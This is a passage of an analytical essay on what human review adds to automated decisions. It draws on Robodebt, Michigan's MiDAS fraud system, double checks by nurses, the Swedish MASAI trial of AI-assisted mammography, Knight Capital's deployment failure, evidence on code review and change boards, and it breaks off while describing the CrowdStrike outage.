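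In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had previously taken a year to review that many people.

Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for evidence. Recipients had to provide it instead, for jobs that might have ended five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. It had reason to expect that many wouldn't respond, because only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients had debts that relied on averaging, or 76% of the people who had been through the online system.

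So the department had removed an investigator as well as an approver. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) observed that the calculation was the same but used different information. Officers had been able to find out how a person's income was spread over the year, so they had rarely needed to guess.

An intermediate stage gives some idea of what officers could do without that power. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Glenn noted that everybody who responded in this period spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation, make a judgement and enter the figures correctly. The public outcry came only after the online system replaced those conversations. This suggests officers may have been correcting many errors, but the online system also handled far more cases, and people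 who didn't respond could end up with an averaged debt in both periods.

### An error rate that seemed reassuring

Glenn's report found the debts accurate on the information that the department held, and noted that about 20% of people who made contact turned out to owe nothing, the same share as under the old process. The unchanged share more likely meant that the new process was missing errors than that removing officers had done no harm. Officers had investigated only the riskiest 7% of discrepancies, while the new system was working through much weaker ones, so an equally thorough check should have cleared a larger share of them. The 20% figure also left out everybody who never got in touch.

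The Ombudsman was also working with false information. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee in 2015.

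Both deceptions concealed that someone had caught the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Because they were reviewing the rule rather than individual debts, a single correct objection from them could have stopped every averaged debt. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging.

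The inquiry's report, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase. According to Information Age, the inquiry concluded that removing people was a key factor in the harm. It based this judgement on documents and testimony, without a comparison group, and averaging would have been unlawful whoever applied it. But the conclusion is persuasive because officers had been getting the real pay records, which would have exposed the errors.

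The shortage of officers had also offered some protection. Officers could investigate only 20,000 cases a year, so the department had to choose those most likely to involve large overpayments. The inquiry thought these cases had probably already yielded most of the money. Once each additional letter cost almost nothing, the department had no reason to leave the remaining discrepancies alone, although many were small or had innocent explanations.

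### The cost of putting people back

Having an employee spend two hours reviewing each of the 62,784 MiDAS findings, at $40 an hour, would have cost about $5 million, a quarter of what the agency later agreed to refund. Leaving out employees also shifted some of the work to judges and claimants. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, and describes claimants taking time off work to attend hearings.

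Review becomes much more costly when claims arrive faster than staff can check them. During the pandemic, Michigan received a flood of claims, many of them from impostors. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, state auditors counted about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. (The same article says that the agency had closed 73% of the 2.1 million investigations recorded since January 2020, which would leave fewer than 600,000 open, so the larger figure may include older cases.)

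It would take 200 people a year to complete 800,000 investigations at half an hour each. Withholding payment was right whenever the claimant was an impostor, because the money would have been almost impossible to recover. But honest claimants in the same queue had lost their jobs and were waiting for the income meant to replace their wages, with no fraud finding to appeal. The audit figures don't show how many of the unpaid claims were honest, so nobody can use them to work out whether the delays did more harm than the prevented fraud would have done.

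Human review doesn't fully explain the backlog. The same auditors found that the agency had undercalculated penalties at least half the time because it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly. In most of the cases they sampled, investigators hadn't tried to identify who made the fraudulent claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that its ageing system and dependence on a vendor made it difficult to make changes.

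A sensible compromise would separate the decision to pay a claim from the decision to accuse a claimant. Software can quickly approve the claims that look normal, and staff can concentrate on confirming the identity of doubtful claimants before money goes out. A finding that somebody lied about wages two years ago is less urgent and can wait until an employee has the payslips. The claimant loses nothing in the meantime if the agency isn't yet collecting.

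### Settlements and new rules

Michigan said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost homes or gone bankrupt. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarises an appeals court's decision that the agency supervisors being sued weren't liable, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

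Australia's government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It settled a class action the following year and reduced all the averaged debts to zero, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily (2023) reports that the settlement was A$1.2 billion and that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

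The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit the systems that make them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would publish their business rules so that outside experts could examine them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, but committed only to considering the framework and the audit body. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) was still arguing for a framework, with tighter controls on riskier decisions and little objection to automatic Medicare rebates.

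Changes affecting the people who review rules have gone further. The inquiry had recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany it to Cabinet, and that departments have a duty to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney considers the reforms overall better at protecting individuals than at removing the deeper causes of such schemes.

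In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency that a fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make one. State law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Having an employee click through the old logic tree might satisfy the wording of that law without preventing many errors. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) includes a less prominent condition that employers' wage records must allow the agency to attribute wages to a particular week. That condition directly addresses the cause of 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 batch, and it would protect claimants whether a person or a computer made the finding.

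## Second checks in hospitals

We can't tell from Michigan's figures how much its caseworkers added, but hospitals have better evidence on what a second person contributes. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them, and many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan. Researchers can watch the nurses and count their errors. In Sweden, researchers randomised about 106,000 women to test what happens when most scans are read by one radiologist instead of two.

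### Two nurses and one calculation

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then identified errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

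The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses did one for 94% of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the required number, were independent, meaning that the second nurse reached an answer without the first nurse's help. Nearly all the others were "primed" checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 100 mg of a drug that comes at 50 mg per millilitre, so the patient should get 2 ml. The first nurse misreads the label as 25 mg per millilitre, draws up 4 ml, and asks a colleague whether 100 divided by 25 is four. The colleague agrees that it is and signs. If the colleague had instead taken the prescription and the vial and worked out the dose alone, they would have got 2 ml, and the two nurses would have noticed that their answers differed. The colleague would miss the error only by misreading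 the label in the same way, so they don't have to be more careful to catch it.

Where the hospital required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook and colleagues therefore found no clear benefit but couldn't rule out a worthwhile one, partly because the comparison group had only 231 doses with no check or an incomplete one. Almost all the double checks were primed, and only 36 were independent, which is far too few to determine whether independent checking works.

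For the other 1,577 doses a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower with the check, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Chance could easily explain the gap between this estimate and the 11% for mandatory checks, so the results don't show that checks work better when nurses choose them. Optional checks might work better because a nurse who asks for one probably has a specific doubt, and a colleague who hears it knows where to look. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in general.

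### What other studies of drug checks add

Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research on double-checking in 2020, but later papers describe their conclusion differently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, does not effectively reduce errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites it as finding insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, because in most of the comparisons researchers hadn't defined an independent check or measured whether nurses did one. The cautious version is more reliable. A hospital that relies on the stronger claim might drop the second nurse, when it could instead keep the first nurse from sharing the answer before the second nurse checks.

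Even a check that works may cost a lot for what it prevents. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The original researchers doubted that this difference was clinically important. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At these rates, a hospital would spend about 124 hours on checks to prevent one error. That would cost about $5,000 at $40 an hour, or twice that if the check occupies both nurses throughout. This estimate is very rough because the two studies probably counted errors differently, but it suggests that a second nurse is good value for a drug that can kill at twice the dose and poor value for a mild painkiller.

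An Italian survey of 89 neonatal units, reported in *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to contradict that. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no second check were not clearly worse than units that checked everything. Checking only high-risk drugs can hardly cause more errors than checking none, so the more likely explanation is that units that single out those drugs notice and report more of their mistakes.

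*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, provides more support for having a second nurse check. Errors were less likely to be harmful when somebody had double-checked the drug. The audit includes only errors, so it can't show how many the checks prevented, but it suggests that checkers may catch the worst ones. Patients and their families, who like vendors who report fraud are not a formal part of the process, helped to detect about one error in ten.

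In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared and gave an opioid in a simulated room with eight planted errors or hazards. The median participant caught or avoided six. Only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy to the drug, and 60% noticed that the names on the wristband and the electronic record differed. The median participant completed only one of the double check's seven items, even though people in a simulation presumably know that somebody is watching.

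*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* attributes this partly to interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and the belief that the check isn't needed. An independent check requires a second person to stop what they're doing and start from the beginning, while a primed check takes only a glance and a signature. The study of oncology nurses adds that double-checking diffuses responsibility, the same mechanism as the "social shirking" Sagan described among guards.

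A hospital in the Australian state of Victoria let a single registered nurse check drugs that had previously needed two, including chemotherapy, variable doses of insulin and high-dose potassium chloride. Over seven months staff reported four errors, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. These numbers are too small to show whether the change affected safety. If the hospital gave about as many doses in both periods, they are consistent with anything from an 80% fall in errors to more than a tripling. With only one nurse checking, there was also one fewer person who could notice and report an error.

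### Thirty-nine pills instead of one

Two nurses who work separately from the same prescription can catch each other's slips, but if the prescription is wrong they will agree on the wrong dose. In 2013 a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when he should have had one. Robert Wachter, a physician who ran the hospital's medical service, interviewed the people involved for a book. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he described the steps that led to the overdose.

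A pharmacist's sensible request for a correction led to a dosing error for a boy who had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one 160 mg pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, and everybody agreed that he should stay on it. Salber writes in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the pharmacist asked the doctor to change the original entry to make the dose 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, but the ordering screen had kept the unit from the last entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the computer multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight. The result was 38.5 pills, which implies that he weighed 38.5 kg.

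The doctor dismissed a computer warning about the dose. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a page from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says that colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts. The order then went to the pharmacist, who also dismissed a warning. Four pharmacists were working in a space that Wachter compares to a motorhome, and their screens kept showing alerts about other drugs. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that the system couldn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so the alert for a 39-fold overdose looked much like any other.

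In earlier years a pharmacy technician would have filled the order from a large jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway through to ask the pharmacist what was going on. By 2013 a $7 million robot packed all the hospital's pills. It probably did the technician's official task, getting the right pills into the packet, at least as well. But a technician might also question an absurd quantity while filling the order, much like the clerk who notices a supplier's new bank account, and the robot had no such function.

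The nurse who received the pills was covering an unfamiliar ward and had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose seemed high and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. The nurse thought the boy might be in a research programme. The order had already gone through a doctor and a pharmacist, and the nurse expected the barcode scanner to show whether the dose was correct.

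The nurse scanned the first pill, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. A barcode scanner compares the pill with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a wrong order. The nurse took the scan as an independent check of the dose, when it only repeated the doctor's entry. Citigroup's three approvers made a similar mistake when they took a shared belief for three separate judgements. The boy swallowed the pills, and hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He recovered after about an extra week in intensive care.

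Wachter's claim about the technician is plausible but can't be tested, and the nurse's behaviour is some evidence against it. The nurse also handled the pills, unwrapping each one until they filled half a cup, and still gave them. The technician would have been better placed to question the dose, though, because the pharmacist was close enough to ask easily and no scanner had just confirmed the number. Since a warning that staff could dismiss had already failed twice, a hospital that wants to keep that protection without going back to jars could set a hard limit that blocks any dose many times the normal maximum until a pharmacist and the doctor have spoken.

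Wachter still didn't think the hospital should go back to paper. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) quotes him as saying that "we are far safer with computers than without them". Paper prescriptions had errors too, such as illegible doses. But the two are hard to compare, because computers also removed informal exchanges between staff. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter recalls that a worried nurse used to tap the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor now sits at a keyboard two floors away. Doctors also stopped visiting the radiology department once they could see scans on their own screens, and lost the conversations they used to have there. A study of about 100,000 reported medication errors attributed 6% of them to technology. Wachter thinks that's probably too low, because people don't report conversations that didn't happen.

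### Replacing the second radiologist in Sweden

Reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, resembles the vigilance task that Bainbridge thought people did badly. A radiologist may look at hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal. Many programmes therefore have two radiologists read each mammogram independently and settle disagreements by discussion, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains for Germany. This is a far better second check than the one Westbrook and colleagues saw on the wards, but it is expensive, and radiologists are scarce.

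Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of equal size. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, scans scoring 9 or below went to one radiologist, and scans scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

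This cut the number of readings by 44%. Sending every scan to a single radiologist would have cut it by 50%, so about one scan in eight must still have had two readers, not counting any discussions of difficult cases. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the earlier detection figures summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

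| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of the cancers in both rows above that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The scoring may have helped by sending the second radiologist scans that were more likely to contain cancer. In the retrospective study of software versions, 87% of the cancers that screening had detected got a score of 10 from the version that MASAI used. If the same share held in Sweden, roughly one in 20 of the scans that went to two radiologists contained a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. A second reader who finds a cancer every 20 scans can stay alert much more easily than one who finds one every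 150 or 200. The drawback is that the other 13% of detectable cancers would have depended on one radiologist and whatever help the software gave.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening can't show how many a weaker check misses, because it doesn't include them. Missed cancers can show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has had a normal screening result, either before her next screening or, if it was her last, within two years. A missed tumour keeps growing until it causes a lump or another symptom, and a doctor then finds it regardless of who read the mammogram. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that interval cancers are typically more aggressive, and that their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works. A company would have the same kind of evidence about its payment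 checks if every wrong payment came to light within two years.

The researchers decided in advance to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, or about one extra case for every 2,800 women. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met the standard.

Some coverage overstated this result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that the AI-supported method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". The difference is roughly 82 women against 93, which chance could easily produce. Chance could just as easily produce most of the differences by cancer type, such as 75 invasive interval cancers against 89, although all three comparisons that Gommers and colleagues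 report favour the AI group. The trial did establish that removing most second readings, with this software in place, didn't cause a large increase in missed cancers.

Interval cancers are also a less sensitive measure than they first appear. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers, and could see signs of cancer in only 31%. The other 69% showed nothing even in hindsight, often perhaps because the tumour grew after the scan. If the Swedish share is similar, most interval cancers would have occurred however many radiologists had looked, and including them makes any difference between the groups look smaller. An 18% rise in all interval cancers, the most that the trial's confidence interval allows,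 could then mean a rise of nearly 60% in the ones that a radiologist could have caught. That is the pessimistic end of the range, and the best estimate is still a fall.

Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, but screen-detected and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the extra tumours must therefore have counterparts in the control group that hadn't caused symptoms within two years. Some of these will probably be found at a later screening, when they are larger and harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding such tumours in the AI group led to needless treatment. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most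 of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That reading is reasonable, but the uncertainty makes the higher sensitivity figure weaker evidence than the interval cancer figures.

### What the trial did not remove

MASAI removed the second radiologist for most scans and gave the first one software at the same time, so it didn't test the effect of removing a checkpoint alone. The Bihar reform had the same limitation, because it removed approvals and added workers' names together. The second radiologist might still be necessary when there is no software, because a single unaided radiologist could miss many more cancers. A third group of women, with one radiologist and no software, would have tested this, but it would be hard to justify offering them a check that everybody expected to be worse.

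The combined result is the useful one for a screening programme choosing between the two systems. It doesn't transfer to a programme that buys different software, or to one that lets the software clear low-scoring scans without a radiologist. In MASAI, a person read every scan. The trial was also too short to test whether radiologists who rely on the software for ten years get worse at reading without it, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account of operators.

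### Why few companies could repeat it

The trial is still the best model for testing the removal of a human check. The researchers chose at random which women would lose the second reader, and they picked an outcome that neither the software nor the radiologists controlled. They also stated beforehand how much extra harm they would accept, which is uncomfortable but better than deciding after seeing the figures. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both. If detection had fallen sharply, the researchers could have stopped the trial long before the data on interval cancers came in.

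Most companies make too few errors to do this. MASAI's result was based on about 175 interval cancers, and the company that makes 10,000 payments a quarter would take more than 12 years to send out that many wrong payments. A large bank or a national benefits agency would reach that number much faster.

A large number of payments doesn't help a trial if nobody finds out which ones were wrong. A missed tumour causes symptoms in either group, but a fake consulting firm can send invoices for years undetected, so the company would have to pay for audits as well as the trial. Removing a payment review can also encourage fraud, whereas removing a radiologist's check doesn't cause more tumours.

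Follow-up also takes time. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. By then newer versions of the software existed. In the retrospective comparison, one of them gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, up from 87%, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. A hospital that installs the new version has good reason to expect similar results, but it hasn't tested that version. A company whose AI agent changes every few months would go through several untested versions before its first trial ended.

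## Knight Capital and the evidence on approving software changes

A software company can't run a trial like the Swedish one before dropping each check, but unlike a hospital, it can try a change on a few machines first and often undo one that goes wrong. People can therefore stop a bad change before or after it goes live, and an error that is invisible at one point may be obvious at the other.

### How a change reaches live systems

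Suppose a developer at an online shop changes the code that calculates delivery charges. The developer works on a private copy, runs automatic tests and asks a colleague to read the changed lines. This last step is called peer review or code review, and many companies block a change until the colleague approves it. Some companies then send the change to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that considers a description of the change, its risks and its timing.

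Next, a person, or now often a program, deploys the change by copying the new code onto the servers that customers use. Somebody then watches error messages and sales, and rolls the change back (restores the previous version) if something breaks.

The reviewer sees the code, and the board usually sees only a summary. The person deploying can check which servers have the new version. Only the person watching afterwards sees how the change behaves with real customers.

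### One server in eight

Knight Capital was a broker whose trades made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in deploying new software. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

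Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It included a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated.

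In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

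The first orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Between about 8:01 and the opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending new orders. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

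Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the open. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too. They hadn't realised that the fault was on the one server without the new code. Undoing the latest change is normally a sensible first response, and it probably seemed so here.

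### Which human step would have helped Knight

| When | Human step | What the person could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | Orders that never stopped |
| July 2012 | Peer review of the new code | Little, since the code worked where Knight installed it |
| July 2012 | Approval by a change board | Probably a plan to update eight servers |
| 27–31 July | A second technician inspects the servers | Old code on one of them |
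| 1 August, 8:01–9:30 | Somebody reads the emails | An error naming a feature unused for nine years |
| 1 August, from 9:30 | Somebody disconnects the router | Positions far above the account's limit |

A review by a second technician is the check most likely to have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have averted the event. If the check took an hour and cost $100, it would pay for itself by preventing one such loss in 4.6 million releases. But the second technician would have had to look at all eight servers. A reviewer who read only the first technician's notes might well have approved the faulty deployment, as Citibank's approvers approved the mistaken Revlon payment.

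A program could have done this check better than a person, because comparing the code on eight servers takes no judgement. Knight's loss is therefore stronger evidence for checking deployments than for having a human do it. A peer reviewer would have needed judgement to help. They might have objected to reusing an old flag while the old code still existed, but only if they knew or asked about a feature that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

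The emails gave Knight another 89 minutes to catch the error. Reading them might not have been enough, because the reader would have had to recognise the name Power Peg and realise that an error message about a disabled feature was urgent. Someone who did both could have stopped the release before Knight lost any money.

After 9:30, Knight could have limited the loss by disconnecting its router, SMARS. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it built up steadily, stopping after five minutes would have kept it to about $50 million. But SMARS handled at least 1% of US share trading, and disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders. Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect it, so they kept looking for the cause. An automatic control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have reacted within seconds, and the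 SEC criticised Knight for not having one.

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident did require Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. When Knight first assessed its controls under the rule, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule.

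### What code reviewers find

Peer review is the most common human check on software changes, and developers disagree about how many faults it stops. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied it at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Developers and managers there said the main reason to review code was to find defects. But only about one in seven of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned a defect, and most of those defects were small errors of logic. About twice as many comments suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read.

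Similarly, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* that about three-quarters of the problems reviewers identified affected how easy the code would be to maintain, not what the program did.

Both results count what reviewers found and leave out the defects they missed, so neither is a catch rate. The studies suggest that much of the benefit of code review lies outside its official purpose of finding defects. A colleague who has read the code can help repair it when the author is unavailable, and clear code is easier to fix in a hurry. Removing the reviewer because a program finds more bugs would lose these benefits.

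Even without a board, peer review can also provide the segregation of duties that regulators often require, as long as the company records the colleague's approval.

### Change boards in the DORA surveys

A board is more independent of the author than a teammate is, but usually knows less about the change. The best-known evidence on whether boards help comes from DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud. Three of its researchers published a book in 2018 based on surveys from 2014 to 2017. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the book found that teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, and that their changes were no less likely to fail. The book also reported that teams using peer review performed better overall, but so did teams with no approval process.

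DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. A clear approval process seemed to help, since respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group.

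DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them together. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a fault, a release of one change fails 2% of the time and a release of 20 fails about 33% of the time. When the large release fails, the team also has 20 possible causes to investigate. DORA's data supported the link between more approvals, larger releases and more failures.

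These results come from surveys in which people described their own organisations at a single point in time. DORA recruited them through email lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours small, frequent, automated releases. People in such organisations may be inclined to think badly of boards that approve changes.

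The 2.6 figure also partly follows from how DORA defined a low performer. It grouped organisations by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service and how often changes failed. The first two measure speed, so a slow approval board pushes an organisation towards the bottom group even if it does not harm reliability.

The causation could also run the other way, since DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to failures, as Amazon did after its own outages.

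The finding on failures is weaker than the one on speed. The survey grouped failure rates into broad bands, the best of which ran from 0% to 15%, so an organisation whose board cut failures from 12% to 3% would stay in the same band. The measure also ignores how much damage a failure does, so Knight's $460 million loss would count as one failed change. And if organisations with boards make larger releases but fail no more often, their individual changes may be safer.

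One sentence in the 2019 report reads as if earlier research had found fewer failures where approval was heavier. This is probably a slip, because according to the next paragraph, that research found no such benefit.

So the surveys are decent evidence that boards slow delivery, but much weaker evidence that they stop no bad changes. That conclusion is still plausible for ordinary changes, because a board that reads summaries is much like the Bihar officials who approved a total without seeing any names. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automatic tests for individual changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones, while the board coordinates teams and advises on important business decisions. DORA also suggests automatic limits that a colleague's approval can't override, for example on changes that would raise computing costs above a set amount.

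### AI-written code and stability

The 2014–2019 surveys are out of date because they describe teams in which people wrote nearly all the code. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed developers in June and July 2025. Nearly all of them used AI at work, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced.

DORA found that people who used AI more also reported more instability, meaning roughly that more of their changes failed or needed repair. According to RedMonk (2025), AI use went from being associated with less software delivered to being associated with more within a year, but it was still associated with more instability. DORA compared people with similar traits, environments and processes, which makes the result somewhat more convincing, although it still relies on self-reports.

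DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats this as a cost, which it calls an instability tax. The report draws on the 2025 research, according to InfoQ (2026), so it isn't a separate finding. DORA describes its financial estimates as highly uncertain. Google Cloud presents the instability as a temporary effect of early adoption and adds a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking a much larger volume of code. The claim that the instability is temporary is a forecast from a company that sells AI tools, though it may be right.

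Failures may have increased at least partly because reviewing hasn't kept up with writing code. If the number of changes doubles and the same reviewers spend the same hours on them, each change gets half the attention, and approval fatigue probably reduces that further. Worse code is a less likely explanation, since AI users in the 2025 research also reported better code quality.

Spotify faced such an increase, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how it reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back. These measures scale better than human approval, because a test can run on twice as many changes without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

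Newer data from the testing company CircleCI, covering more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026, points to some improvement. According to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), the success rate of tests on the main shared copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low. But most teams weren't delivering faster, because reviewing and integrating changes hadn't become nearly as easy as starting them. The recovery doesn't contradict DORA's finding, because changes that pass tests before release can still fail afterwards.

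### CrowdStrike's faulty file

Automatic checks can fail the way people do when they share a mistaken belief. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimates that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Withdrawing the update didn't repair those machines, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

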